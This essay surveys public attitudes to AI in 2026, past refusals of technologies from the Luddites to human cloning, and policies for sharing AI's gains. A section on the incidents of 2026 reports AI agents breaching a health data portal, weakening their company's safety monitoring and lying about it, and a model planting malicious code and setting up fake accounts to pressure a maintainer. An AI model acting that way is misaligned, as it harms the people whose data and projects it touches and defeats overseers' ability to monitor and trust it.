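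King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports why people limit their use. The most common reason, at 29%, was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, followed by a preference for their current way of working, at 22%. If these are shares of the people who limit their use, then about 12% of all adults do so because of data concerns and about 9% because they prefer their current way of working. Because the first reason includes compliance, people could choose it without having any objection of their own. For example, a nurse could choose it because her hospital forbids staff to paste patients' notes into a chatbot.

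People can limit their use of AI without opposing it, so the 42% is not the size of a movement against AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day but never mentions their health to it is limiting their use, and some people who limit their use told Deltapoll they feel positive about AI. Someone who has never opened a chatbot has no use to limit and might well have answered no.

Lack of skill does not seem to explain much of why people limit their use of AI, according to King's College London, so "avoidance" is a fair word for most of it. That may not be true of people who don't use AI at all, as the Italian survey of non-users showed.

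In this same British survey, 70% of respondents told Devlin's institute that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. Personal limits mostly cover uses that people start themselves. A patient can decide not to ask a chatbot about a rash, but may never learn that software helped read their scan.

### How the wording changes the answer

Deltapoll found that 52% of UK adults saw more risks than benefits in AI and 34% saw more benefits. Opinion was slightly more favourable in October 2023, when the figures were 48% and 38%. Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), asked a similar question in the same month as the newer poll but let people say that risks and benefits were equal. In that survey, 43% chose the middle answer, 38% saw more risks and 13% saw more benefits. The two samples differ a little, but the middle answer seems to have drawn more people from the favourable side than from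 the unfavourable one, so much of the favourable opinion of AI may be weakly held.

American polls show the same effect. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five of them for Our World in Data. He used only polls that choose people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. One, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, was about the next decade. In another, Gallup and Bentley University asked people whether AI does more harm than good, and Semafor reports that nearly four in ten said it does. The table shows the four polls whose answers are easiest to compare.

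| Poll, all in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |

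The share of Americans who answered positively about AI ranges from 9% to 34% across the polls, so a headline figure depends heavily on which poll the writer picked. In Pew's poll, 37% chose the middle answer. But negative answers outnumber positive ones in every poll, and most of the strong opinions are negative. In the fifth poll, which Ipsos ran in October, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

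Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, so this measure shows no growing backlash.

In the Gallup and Bentley poll, by contrast, attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, when the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 31% to nearly 40% (Gallup, 2026). Both polls could be right, since someone who was already worried in 2023 may only recently have concluded that the harm outweighs the good.

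### Young people

In Britain, members of Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, are more likely than older people to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use. They tend to see more risks than benefits. They limit their use partly because they use AI more. A student who writes with a chatbot every day has to decide which essays to write alone, while a pensioner who doesn't use one never faces that choice.

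The fullest American data come from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29. About half use AI at least weekly, almost the same as in 2025, while 19% never use it. Their feelings about AI changed much more over the year. The share who said it made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who said it made them angry rose from 22% to 31%.

Anger was much more common among people who never use AI (59%) than among daily users (18%). But only 19% of the young people surveyed never use AI, so angry non-users were about 11% of the whole sample. Since 31% of the sample was angry, nearly two-thirds of the angry respondents use AI at least occasionally.

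Young people who use AI daily are happier with it than their peers, but the share of them who felt excited about it also fell, by 18 points in a year to 44%. Regular use therefore did not prevent a drop in enthusiasm, although the survey questioned different people each year and some enthusiasts of 2025 may since have cut back.

Work is one likely cause of the anger. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski says he suspects that it comes from worse prospects for people entering the job market. Among young people with jobs, 48% told Gallup that AI's risks at work outweigh its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Eight in ten of the whole sample also thought that AI built to finish tasks faster would probably make it harder to learn. Yet 52% of school students expected to need AI skills for further education, up from 47%. This resembles the pressure that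 American parents felt in the experiment on premium subscriptions.

Young people can expect to benefit from AI and still dislike its effect on other people. The ONS found that 47% of British people aged 16 to 29 thought AI would benefit them, compared with 36% of all adults. In the United States, nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 thought it did more harm than good.

Attitudes to AI differ by gender as well as age. In King's College London's April 2026 survey of 2,000 people, 48% said they would rather avoid AI. Only 18% of women thought AI was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed, while men were much more evenly split. University students like AI more than the general public does, but the gap exists among them too, with 52% of men and 39% of women calling it positive for humanity. Low use is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference.

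### A worry of rich English-speaking countries

Most of the surveys above come from two countries where people are more anxious about AI than in much of the world. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. Gault notes that the exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Canada, Britain, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Malta also ranked near the top for worry.

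Ipsos found much the same in a separate survey of 32 countries. Its *The British reserve* reports that products using AI make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and excite 29%, compared with an average of 51%. British excitement fell by eight points in a year. People in Asia and Latin America were generally more excited than people in Europe and North America.

Nobody has a good explanation yet. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested to Gault that people who are already anxious about other things may carry that anxiety over to AI, which is plausible for Palestine but hard to test for New Zealand. Another possibility is that attitudes depend on what AI would replace. A medical chatbot adds something for a family in a town with no doctor, but a family that already has a good doctor may see it as the first step towards losing her. If so, attitudes in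 poorer countries could become more negative as their services improve, but none of these surveys included questions about this.

In some countries, enthusiasm for AI and use of it rise together. Google, which sells AI, published a survey in which 69% of people in both India and Mexico were more excited than concerned about AI. Use had grown by 14 percentage points in India and 23 in Mexico. But use can evidently grow without widespread enthusiasm. In the United States, only 33% were more excited than concerned, yet the share using chatbots rose from 29% to 40% in a year.

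### What people do

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while daily use rose from 14% to 21%. AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) summarizes Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults. Of those under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to affect society badly.

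The share of Americans who don't use AI depends on what counts as AI. It was 27% when Quinnipiac asked about AI in general, 38% when NORC asked about AI in everyday life, and 51% when Pew asked about chatbots. Someone who uses a smart speaker or reads the AI summary above search results could be a user in one poll and a non-user in another. International figures vary even more. Gault reports that a median of 43% of people in Gallup's 37 countries used AI every day, while Microsoft estimates that under a fifth of the world's working-age people used generative AI at all in a given quarter. The choice of countries may explain some of that gap, but surely not all of it.

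User totals like the one in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) also don't show most of the behaviour that the British survey measured. Someone who cuts back from twenty questions a day to one a month still counts as a user, so the total could keep rising while 42% of adults limit their use. It would fall only if more people stopped using AI altogether than started.

The same problem affects attempts to judge QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. ChatGPT kept gaining users through the summer of 2026 despite the campaign, but new users could have hidden many departures, and anyone who cancelled a subscription but kept using the free version would still count as a user. Gemini's and Claude's shares of website visits rose, which may be because some people switched to them or, more simply, because they improved. Counting paid subscriptions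 lost and regained would be a fairer test of the campaign than counting weekly users.

Comparing tasks gives better evidence of selective use. Quinnipiac found that about half of American adults use AI to research topics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In that poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the coming elections, and 10% to decide how to vote. Some of the others will have had no interest in the elections, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many people who use AI for research do not want its help with their vote.

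### Using what they don't trust

Gallup's study of 37 countries found that people who use AI more often usually trust it more and worry less. The study does not show whether experience builds trust or whether trusting people use AI more. Diego-Rosell also warns that it measured only one kind of trust, which is whether people expect accurate information.

People often use AI without much of that kind of trust. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 77% of British university students use AI at least a few times a month. Well over four in five of the students who use it have run into problems, most often factual errors (37%) and invented sources, quotations or statistics (31%). Only 43% of students say they usually or always check the results. In Gallup's survey of Generation Z, 69% of workers would trust work done without AI more,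 and 28% would trust work done with its help more.

A student drafting an essay can still save time with an AI tool that is wrong one time in ten, if its mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. The same error rate would be a reason not to use AI for a prescription.

A second kind of trust concerns the companies. Semafor reports that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Britain, 65% of people expect the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% expect society to share them fairly. People who expect the wealthy to benefit most largely agree with those who think ownership decides the outcome, and making chatbots more accurate would not address their concern.

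### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 the public also learned that AI agents had done harmful things nobody asked them to do. By mid-October, Fortune reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November. ABC News described two later cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

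Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October and said that no harm resulted.

These events resemble the turning point in the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, where an agent's small thefts persuade millions of people to refuse AI. No such refusal has appeared in the figures so far. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users after the June incidents, though many of them were not yet public.

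Opinion has perhaps moved a little. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share with that view at 63%, and AP-NORC's late September poll put it at 64%. YouGov (2026) had found 71% in early May, before most of the incidents, so there is no sign of a jump on this question. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a September poll, describes growing worry, especially among Democrats, 53% of whom called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

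Gault points out that Americans had also spent months hearing AI companies' staff warn that the technology could end all life, so we can't use the polls to separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the warnings. The September polls also predate the October disclosures. Most importantly, none of these surveys included a question about whether an incident had led people to use AI less.

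Such incidents might change votes more than habits, because people can't prevent them by avoiding AI. An Australian whose records are in the Medicare portal can't protect them by giving up chatbots, because the agent that got in was not hers. Refusing AI helps against harms that come through a person's own use, such as a leaked conversation, but only rules and better security help against other people's agents. Large majorities want rules. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Quinnipiac University found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. In Britain, 66% wanted close regulation even if it slowed development.

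### Which reasons would fade as AI improves

AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but better products did not clearly win people over. Use rose in nearly every survey, while the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI did not change. Generation Z became less impressed as the products improved, and the share who agreed that AI helps them finish work faster fell by ten percentage points, to 56%. Their expectations may have risen faster than the products improved, or they may have spent more time correcting mistakes.

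Complaints about errors are the most likely to fade. Ipsos suggests that British excitement fell partly because people feel AI is not living up to the hype, which more reliable systems would address. But errors were not among the top two reasons people in the British survey gave for limiting their use, so fixing them might not reduce the 42% by much.

Privacy concerns could ease or grow. A model that runs on a person's own laptop keeps the conversation there, and an employer that banned public AI systems may approve a secure one. But an agent that books a holiday needs access to email, a calendar and a bank card. As agents become more useful, they will need more access, giving people who already worry about what they type into a chatbot much more reason to worry.

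Some people who prefer their existing ways of working will probably keep that preference however good AI gets. A carpenter who enjoys drawing plans by hand doesn't stop enjoying it when the software improves. Others in that 22% may dislike learning a new system, and they could come to use AI once it is part of software they already know, much as ChatGPT's users took up reasoning models when OpenAI switched them over automatically.

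Fears about jobs and learning are likely to grow as AI becomes more capable. In King's College London's April survey, 38% of British workers were worried that AI would replace them, and more capable AI would give them more reason to worry. Students have less reason to practise writing when a chatbot can write a perfect essay than when it can only write a mediocre one, unless its makers or the school design it to teach. Concern about human survival also depends on how capable AI becomes, and on whether researchers can show that it does what people intend.

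## When societies turned technologies down

Fear of a technology has sometimes kept it out of a country for decades and sometimes hardly slowed it. English textile workers and farm labourers smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. More recently, Germany has abandoned nuclear power, most of Europe has refused to grow genetically modified crops, and governments almost everywhere have rejected human cloning. How long each refusal has lasted depended a good deal on who was refusing and what they had to give up.

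### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in organised raids, mostly in 1811 and 1812. Griffin shows in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that machine breakers usually objected to what employers did with machines, though "Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes new technology. Stocking frames, which knit hosiery, had already been in use for about two centuries. The Nottinghamshire knitters wanted fair rates of pay, properly apprenticed workers, and an end to the wide frames that made cheap stockings.

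The Luddite protests began quite gently in early 1811, when knitters at Arnold removed the jack-wires from knitting frames and left them in churches, to be held until employers treated workers better. When that failed, they broke about 60 frames in one night. In November, raiders at Bulwell destroyed a hosier's wide frames but left the standard ones alone. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed finished cloth by hand, objected more directly to the technology, because shearing frames did their whole job.

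Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent some 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame-breaking* estimates that the Luddites smashed about 1,000 stocking frames between 1811 and 1817, but the raids in Nottinghamshire had stopped by the summer of 1812. Knitters won some pay rises, which employers often failed to honour, but did not keep the machines out.

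Some earlier refusals had lasted longer. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 prevented widespread use of the spinning jenny, which spins many threads at once, until the late 1780s. In Lancashire, crowds burned the first jennies in the late 1760s but soon tolerated them, because the growing cotton industry had other work for the people the machines displaced. Resistance also depended on how workers divided up their tasks. Yorkshire journeymen accepted a machine for scribbling, or combing out wool, because scribbling was only one of their tasks. In the West Country, specialist scribblers depended on that work for their entire living, and they fought the same machine for years.

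A district that kept machines out could still lose its trade to one that didn't. Griffin writes that competition from mechanised Yorkshire put almost all of the once huge cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia out of work. Those weavers had no border to protect them because their competitors were also English.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers had more success resisting machines, at least for a while. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income when done by hand. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one tenfold. In August 1830 a gang in Kent began breaking the machines. Its members got only four days in jail, which labourers elsewhere took as a sign that the gang had been in the right. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, many in the name of an imaginary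 Captain Swing.

Historians have also blamed the riots on bad harvests, poor relief and the loss of common land. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much the machines contributed. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added data from farming surveys, and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

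Comparing riots in parishes with and without threshing machines could be misleading, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying one. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers tended to grow on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, though not in earlier decades. From this pattern, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

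That number is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is probably so large because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had a published advertisement mentioning one. If the data capture about 11% of machines, each recorded machine stands for roughly nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine is closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large. The method also assumes that soil affected rioting only through the machines. The parishes' similar population density, occupations and poor relief make this more plausible, but wheat country may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

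The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, leaving labourers with no cow or sheep to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because the soil method works poorly on the smaller groups of parishes.

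Soldiers put down the riots and courts passed 252 death sentences, but according to the agricultural historian E. J. T. Collins, many farmers still laid their machines aside to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. They could afford to do so because the Corn Laws protected them from cheap foreign grain, and because they paid for poor relief through local taxes, so some of what a machine saved in wages was lost to higher taxes.

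The machines spread faster again after 1835, when farms needed more labour, and especially after 1850, when workers were leaving the countryside. Even in the 1860s, employers were careful not to displace too many people at once. Many had at first threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for barley. In a 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines*, Voth and Caprettini reported that patenting and technology adoption slowed for decades in areas with riots. This finding deserves less weight than the rest because the published article leaves it out.

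### Nuclear power

While rioters could delay a machine, voters and governments could close a whole industry. Campaigns against nuclear power usually began among people who lived near a planned plant and then grew into national movements. Campaigners could point to well-known accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990.

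Germany gave up nuclear power and France kept it, although both had seen the same accidents. Germany had plenty of coal and got less than a quarter of its electricity from reactors. Its Green party, which had roots in the anti-nuclear movement, entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima and took eight of the 17 offline. The last three closed in April 2023.

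France had little coal, oil or gas. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government had a state-owned company build dozens of reactors, with very little debate in parliament. Nuclear power now supplies about two-thirds of French electricity. France had large protests too, but by the time of Chernobyl its government could not have closed the reactors without replacing most of the country's power supply.

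Having a substitute doesn't fully explain why societies give up a technology. When Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany in 2022, Germany's remaining reactors became far more valuable, but the government kept them open for only three and a half extra months. The operators had been preparing to close them for a decade, and the Greens were back in office.

Cost is hard to separate from opposition. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, says that safety regulation has raised the cost of building plants in the United States tenfold. It argues that refusal reinforces itself because companies that build fewer plants learn less about building them cheaply, so the plants stay too expensive to compete.

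Some apparent refusals of nuclear power were probably decisions not to buy something overpriced. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. France wanted its newest reactor, at Flamanville, but it started supplying power only in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget.

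A few countries have now changed their minds about nuclear power because of gas prices, climate targets and growing demand for electricity. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to help power data centres, and the reactor's owner plans to restart it. Germany would find it much harder to go back because the owners of its closed reactors have been dismantling them.

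### Genetically modified crops

Most Europeans have lost very little from Europe's refusal of genetically modified crops. These crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, usually to make the plant resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers took them up quickly from 1996 and now plant them on more than 90% of their maize, soya and cotton land. Brazil and Argentina also grow them widely.

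Genetically modified crops reached Europe just as the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying beef was safe. Many shoppers no longer trusted official assurances about food, and supermarkets dropped modified ingredients. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 it has let member countries ban the planting of approved crops, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one modified crop, a variety of maize, mostly in Spain.

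Most of the gains from genetically modified crops would have gone to farmers, and European shoppers would hardly have noticed them. The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with bigger gains in developing countries. Europe also never gave up the technology completely. It imports millions of tonnes of modified soya a year to feed its animals, although its own farmers aren't allowed to grow it.

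Rejecting golden rice is much harder to defend. Scientists announced the rice in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. The Philippine government approved planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers' and environmental groups challenged it.

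Opponents caused only part of the delay to golden rice. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded poorly in trials. Vitamin A capsules and fortified food also prevent many of the same deaths, so multiplying annual deaths from vitamin A deficiency by the years of delay would overstate the harm from opposition. But capsules don't reach every village, and most of the people who stopped the planting were not parents of the children at risk.

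### Human cloning

No government has had to fight hard to keep people from cloning themselves. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. The refusal has held for almost 30 years, even though there is no binding world treaty and the United States has no national ban.

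The rejection of human cloning did not always look so secure. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the technology magazine WIRED regularly argued that human cloning was coming and that everyone should get used to it. One contributor, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the fear of clones a form of racism.

Hardly anyone wanted human cloning enough to fight for it. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and no responsible doctor would offer a patient those odds. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) also disturbed many people when the first baby was born in 1978, but it gave infertile couples something they badly wanted, and more than ten million births have followed. Couples who can use IVF, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption have little reason to want a clone.

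Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives more credit to moral restraint. She says cloning and genetically altering humans would make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who used CRISPR on babies. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reply that a country would wait many decades for any advantage from cloning, so one generation of restraint proves little. They are probably right about cloning, but their reply is weaker for altering genes to prevent disease, because parents would see the benefit in their own child.

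### What the lasting refusals had in common

| Case | Who refused | What users would have gained | Substitute | Cost against rivals | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines in England | Skilled workers | Cheaper cloth | Hand work and older machines | High, even within England | About a year for the main Luddite raids; several years in some earlier cases |
| Threshing machines in England | Labourers, then cautious farmers | Five to ten times the output per thresher | The flail | Low under the Corn Laws | About five years, with some caution for 30 |
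| Nuclear power in Germany | Voters and governments | Low-carbon power and cleaner air | Coal, gas and renewables | Higher energy costs for industry | Since 2011, and hard to reverse |
| Modified crops in Europe | Shoppers, supermarkets and governments | Higher yields for farmers | Ordinary seed and imports | Low for shoppers, higher for farmers | Since 1998, with exceptions |
| Golden rice in the Philippines | Campaigners and courts | Fewer blind and dying children | Capsules and fortified food, for those they reach | Little | Most of the years since 2000, partly for technical reasons |
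| Human cloning | Nearly all governments and scientists | A genetic copy, which few people want | IVF, donors and adoption | None so far | Since 1997 |

Refusals lasted when people could get most of what they wanted in some other way and the law supported them, as was the case for German voters. The Luddites could still work by hand, but they had no vote, and the state sent troops to protect their employers' machines. Golden rice shows that a refusal can also last when the people who would benefit have little say. These are only six cases, all famous, so the pattern is rough.

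AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because they were concerned about harm to others. The Luddites would not qualify, since they were protecting their own livelihoods. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three cases that the group has investigated, including nuclear power. A longer list of cases it has not investigated includes genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of humans.

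The other two cases involve far more money. Geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, could limit global warming, with benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at an annual cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several, and the lack of an earlier trial may have delayed the vaccines by over a month. The group estimates the lives lost at "many thousands" in one place and at between 100,000 and a million in another.

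AI Impacts recognises that its biggest problem is working out who had an incentive to use each technology. A cooler planet would be worth trillions to the world, but whoever sprayed particles into the atmosphere to cool it could not charge everyone who benefited. Similarly, people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but seldom thank them when it goes well. Such cases show that societies often pass up large benefits, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would pass up large profits.

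In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back from technologies, because weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember while projects that nobody built are mostly forgotten. He lists dozens, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. Some of his explanations are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but the electric cars' weak batteries seem a sufficient reason. His list is also biased because it includes only refusals. A fairer test would take every technology that people seriously tried to stop and count how often they succeeded.

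### Do refusals only delay things?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, think that people can delay but not stop a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they argue, because coal and gas do the same job. They point to restrictions that failed, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded, and American limits on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread online. They consider nuclear weapons the real test, since these have no equal substitute, and many countries built them.

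The result of that test is less clear than they suggest. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, and says most ended without a bomb. Nobody prevented nuclear weapons from existing, and nine countries have them now. Pressure and treaties kept that number small, although many states that stopped could rely on an ally's weapons, which is again a kind of substitute.

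Other critics dispute the determinism itself. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. That is a hope about the future, and the historical cases can't settle it. But even if refusal "only" delays a technology, the delay can matter a lot, since 30 years would let most people now in middle age finish their careers.

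### What carries over to AI

AI is many products, so no country will accept or refuse it in a single decision. Some uses resemble modified crops in Europe, because a court that keeps human judges, or a newspaper that keeps human writers, gives up little that its public can see. AI-assisted diagnosis could be more like golden rice. If officials in a city with good hospitals kept it out of a region with no doctors, the people in that region would lose most, though they hadn't made the decision.

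Refusal is harder to enforce when people use a technology in private. Labourers could see which farmer had a threshing machine, and protesters can find a field of genetically modified rice, but nobody can see whether a translator used a chatbot. Users also benefit from AI directly and immediately, as IVF patients did from IVF, whereas modified maize gave European shoppers almost nothing.

AI is also harder to ban because it can be copied. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after a ban, much as encryption software kept spreading in the 1990s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules can prevent innovation much more easily than the spread of existing technology. If so, governments have a better chance of stopping the next generation of AI than of withdrawing the present one. AI's military value makes even that harder, because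 a government that fears its rival's AI-guided weapons will not see ordinary weapons as a substitute.

Large data centres are much easier to find. They need land, power lines and local permits, so residents can oppose them as they once opposed reactors. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan for states to ban the training of AI models above a set amount of computing, track new chips, and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could still run existing models, so the plan would not help someone who wants to deal with a human clerk. A town that rejects a data centre while its residents keep using chatbots is much like Europe, which grows few genetically modified crops but imports genetically modified soya.

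Monitoring also has to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work. AI Impacts points out that a reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre that trains an AI model may look just like one that updates a search engine. It adds that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single very powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. For anyone who fears this, a refusal as patchy as the one against nuclear power would be a failure.

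After 1830, a farmer could put away his threshing machine and have his men use flails again because they still knew how. Refusing AI will be much harder once the people who could do the work without it are gone.

The machine breakers' history also gives some idea of who might resist AI most strongly. An accountant for whom AI does one task of many is like the Yorkshire journeymen, while an illustrator who loses all her commissions is like the West Country scribblers. Rioting was less closely tied to threshing machines near factory towns because labourers there had other work they could go to. If AI replaced people in many occupations at once, fewer of them would have that option, though in a democracy they could vote, which the labourers of 1830 could not.

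## Policies that share the gains and keep refusal possible

People who lose work to AI can vote, unlike the farm labourers of 1830. They could vote for a share of what AI earns, or for laws that keep human clerks available. A secure income makes it easier for people to refuse AI, but a country that limits AI has less AI income to share.

### Five ways to share the gains

| Instrument | How it works | Who pays | How it can fail |
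|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The state pays everyone a regular sum, whether or not they work | Taxpayers | It is too small to live on, or a later government cuts it |
| Public wealth fund | The state owns shares and pays citizens from the returns | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Share prices fall, or politicians divert the money |
| Tax on AI profits or use | Companies pay part of their earnings, or a charge on each use of AI | Owners, and customers if prices rise | Companies move profits abroad or make none |
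| Personal capital account | Each person owns investments in their own name | Taxpayers, companies and families | It grows slowly, and poorer people have to spend it early |
| Public compute | The state owns data centres and rents out or gives away capacity | Taxpayers | Chips go out of date, or officials choose users badly |

Governments can combine these policies. A tax on AI profits could buy shares for a wealth fund, and the fund's returns could pay a basic income.

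The main problem with a basic income is its cost. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States would cost $3.2 trillion a year. Amodei has imagined AI and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year, so the government could take all of that and still not cover the payments.

A negative income tax costs less than a basic income because it pays people only while their earnings are low. Suppose the state guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar a person earns. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and the payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures with an automated multi-agent method and favours a phased strategy built around a tax of this kind. But the saving depends on most people having jobs. If AI took most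 jobs, nearly everyone would draw the full $12,000, and the scheme would cost about as much as a basic income.

Even a government that planned no new payments might need new taxes. Anthropic (2026) points out in its June economic policy framework that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital. Suppose output is 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to capital. If the state takes 25% of wages and 10% of capital income, it collects 19. If AI then raises output to 150 while wages fall to 30, capital income rises to 120 and the state collects 19.5. This is barely more than before, although the economy has grown by half and many more people need help.

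Brookings, a think tank, lists proposals to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Tokens are easy to count, but taxing them would raise the cost of a charity's free tutor as much as that of a bank's trading software. A tax on profits would spare the charity's tutor, but it would collect nothing from a company that loses money. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests studying windfall taxes, which apply only to unusually high profits, and fiscal rules that adapt as conditions change.

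Restrepo has raised the idea of treating compute as a public resource. Britain's publicly funded Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in Bristol in 2025, gives researchers time on more than 5,000 AI chips. Such access helps people with research projects, but it doesn't replace the income of a translator who has lost her clients. The state could rent out the capacity and share the income, though it would be running a business whose equipment loses much of its value within a few years. A government that owned most of a country's compute could also decide who may use AI, which would worry anyone who fears concentrated power.

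### Alaska's oil dividend

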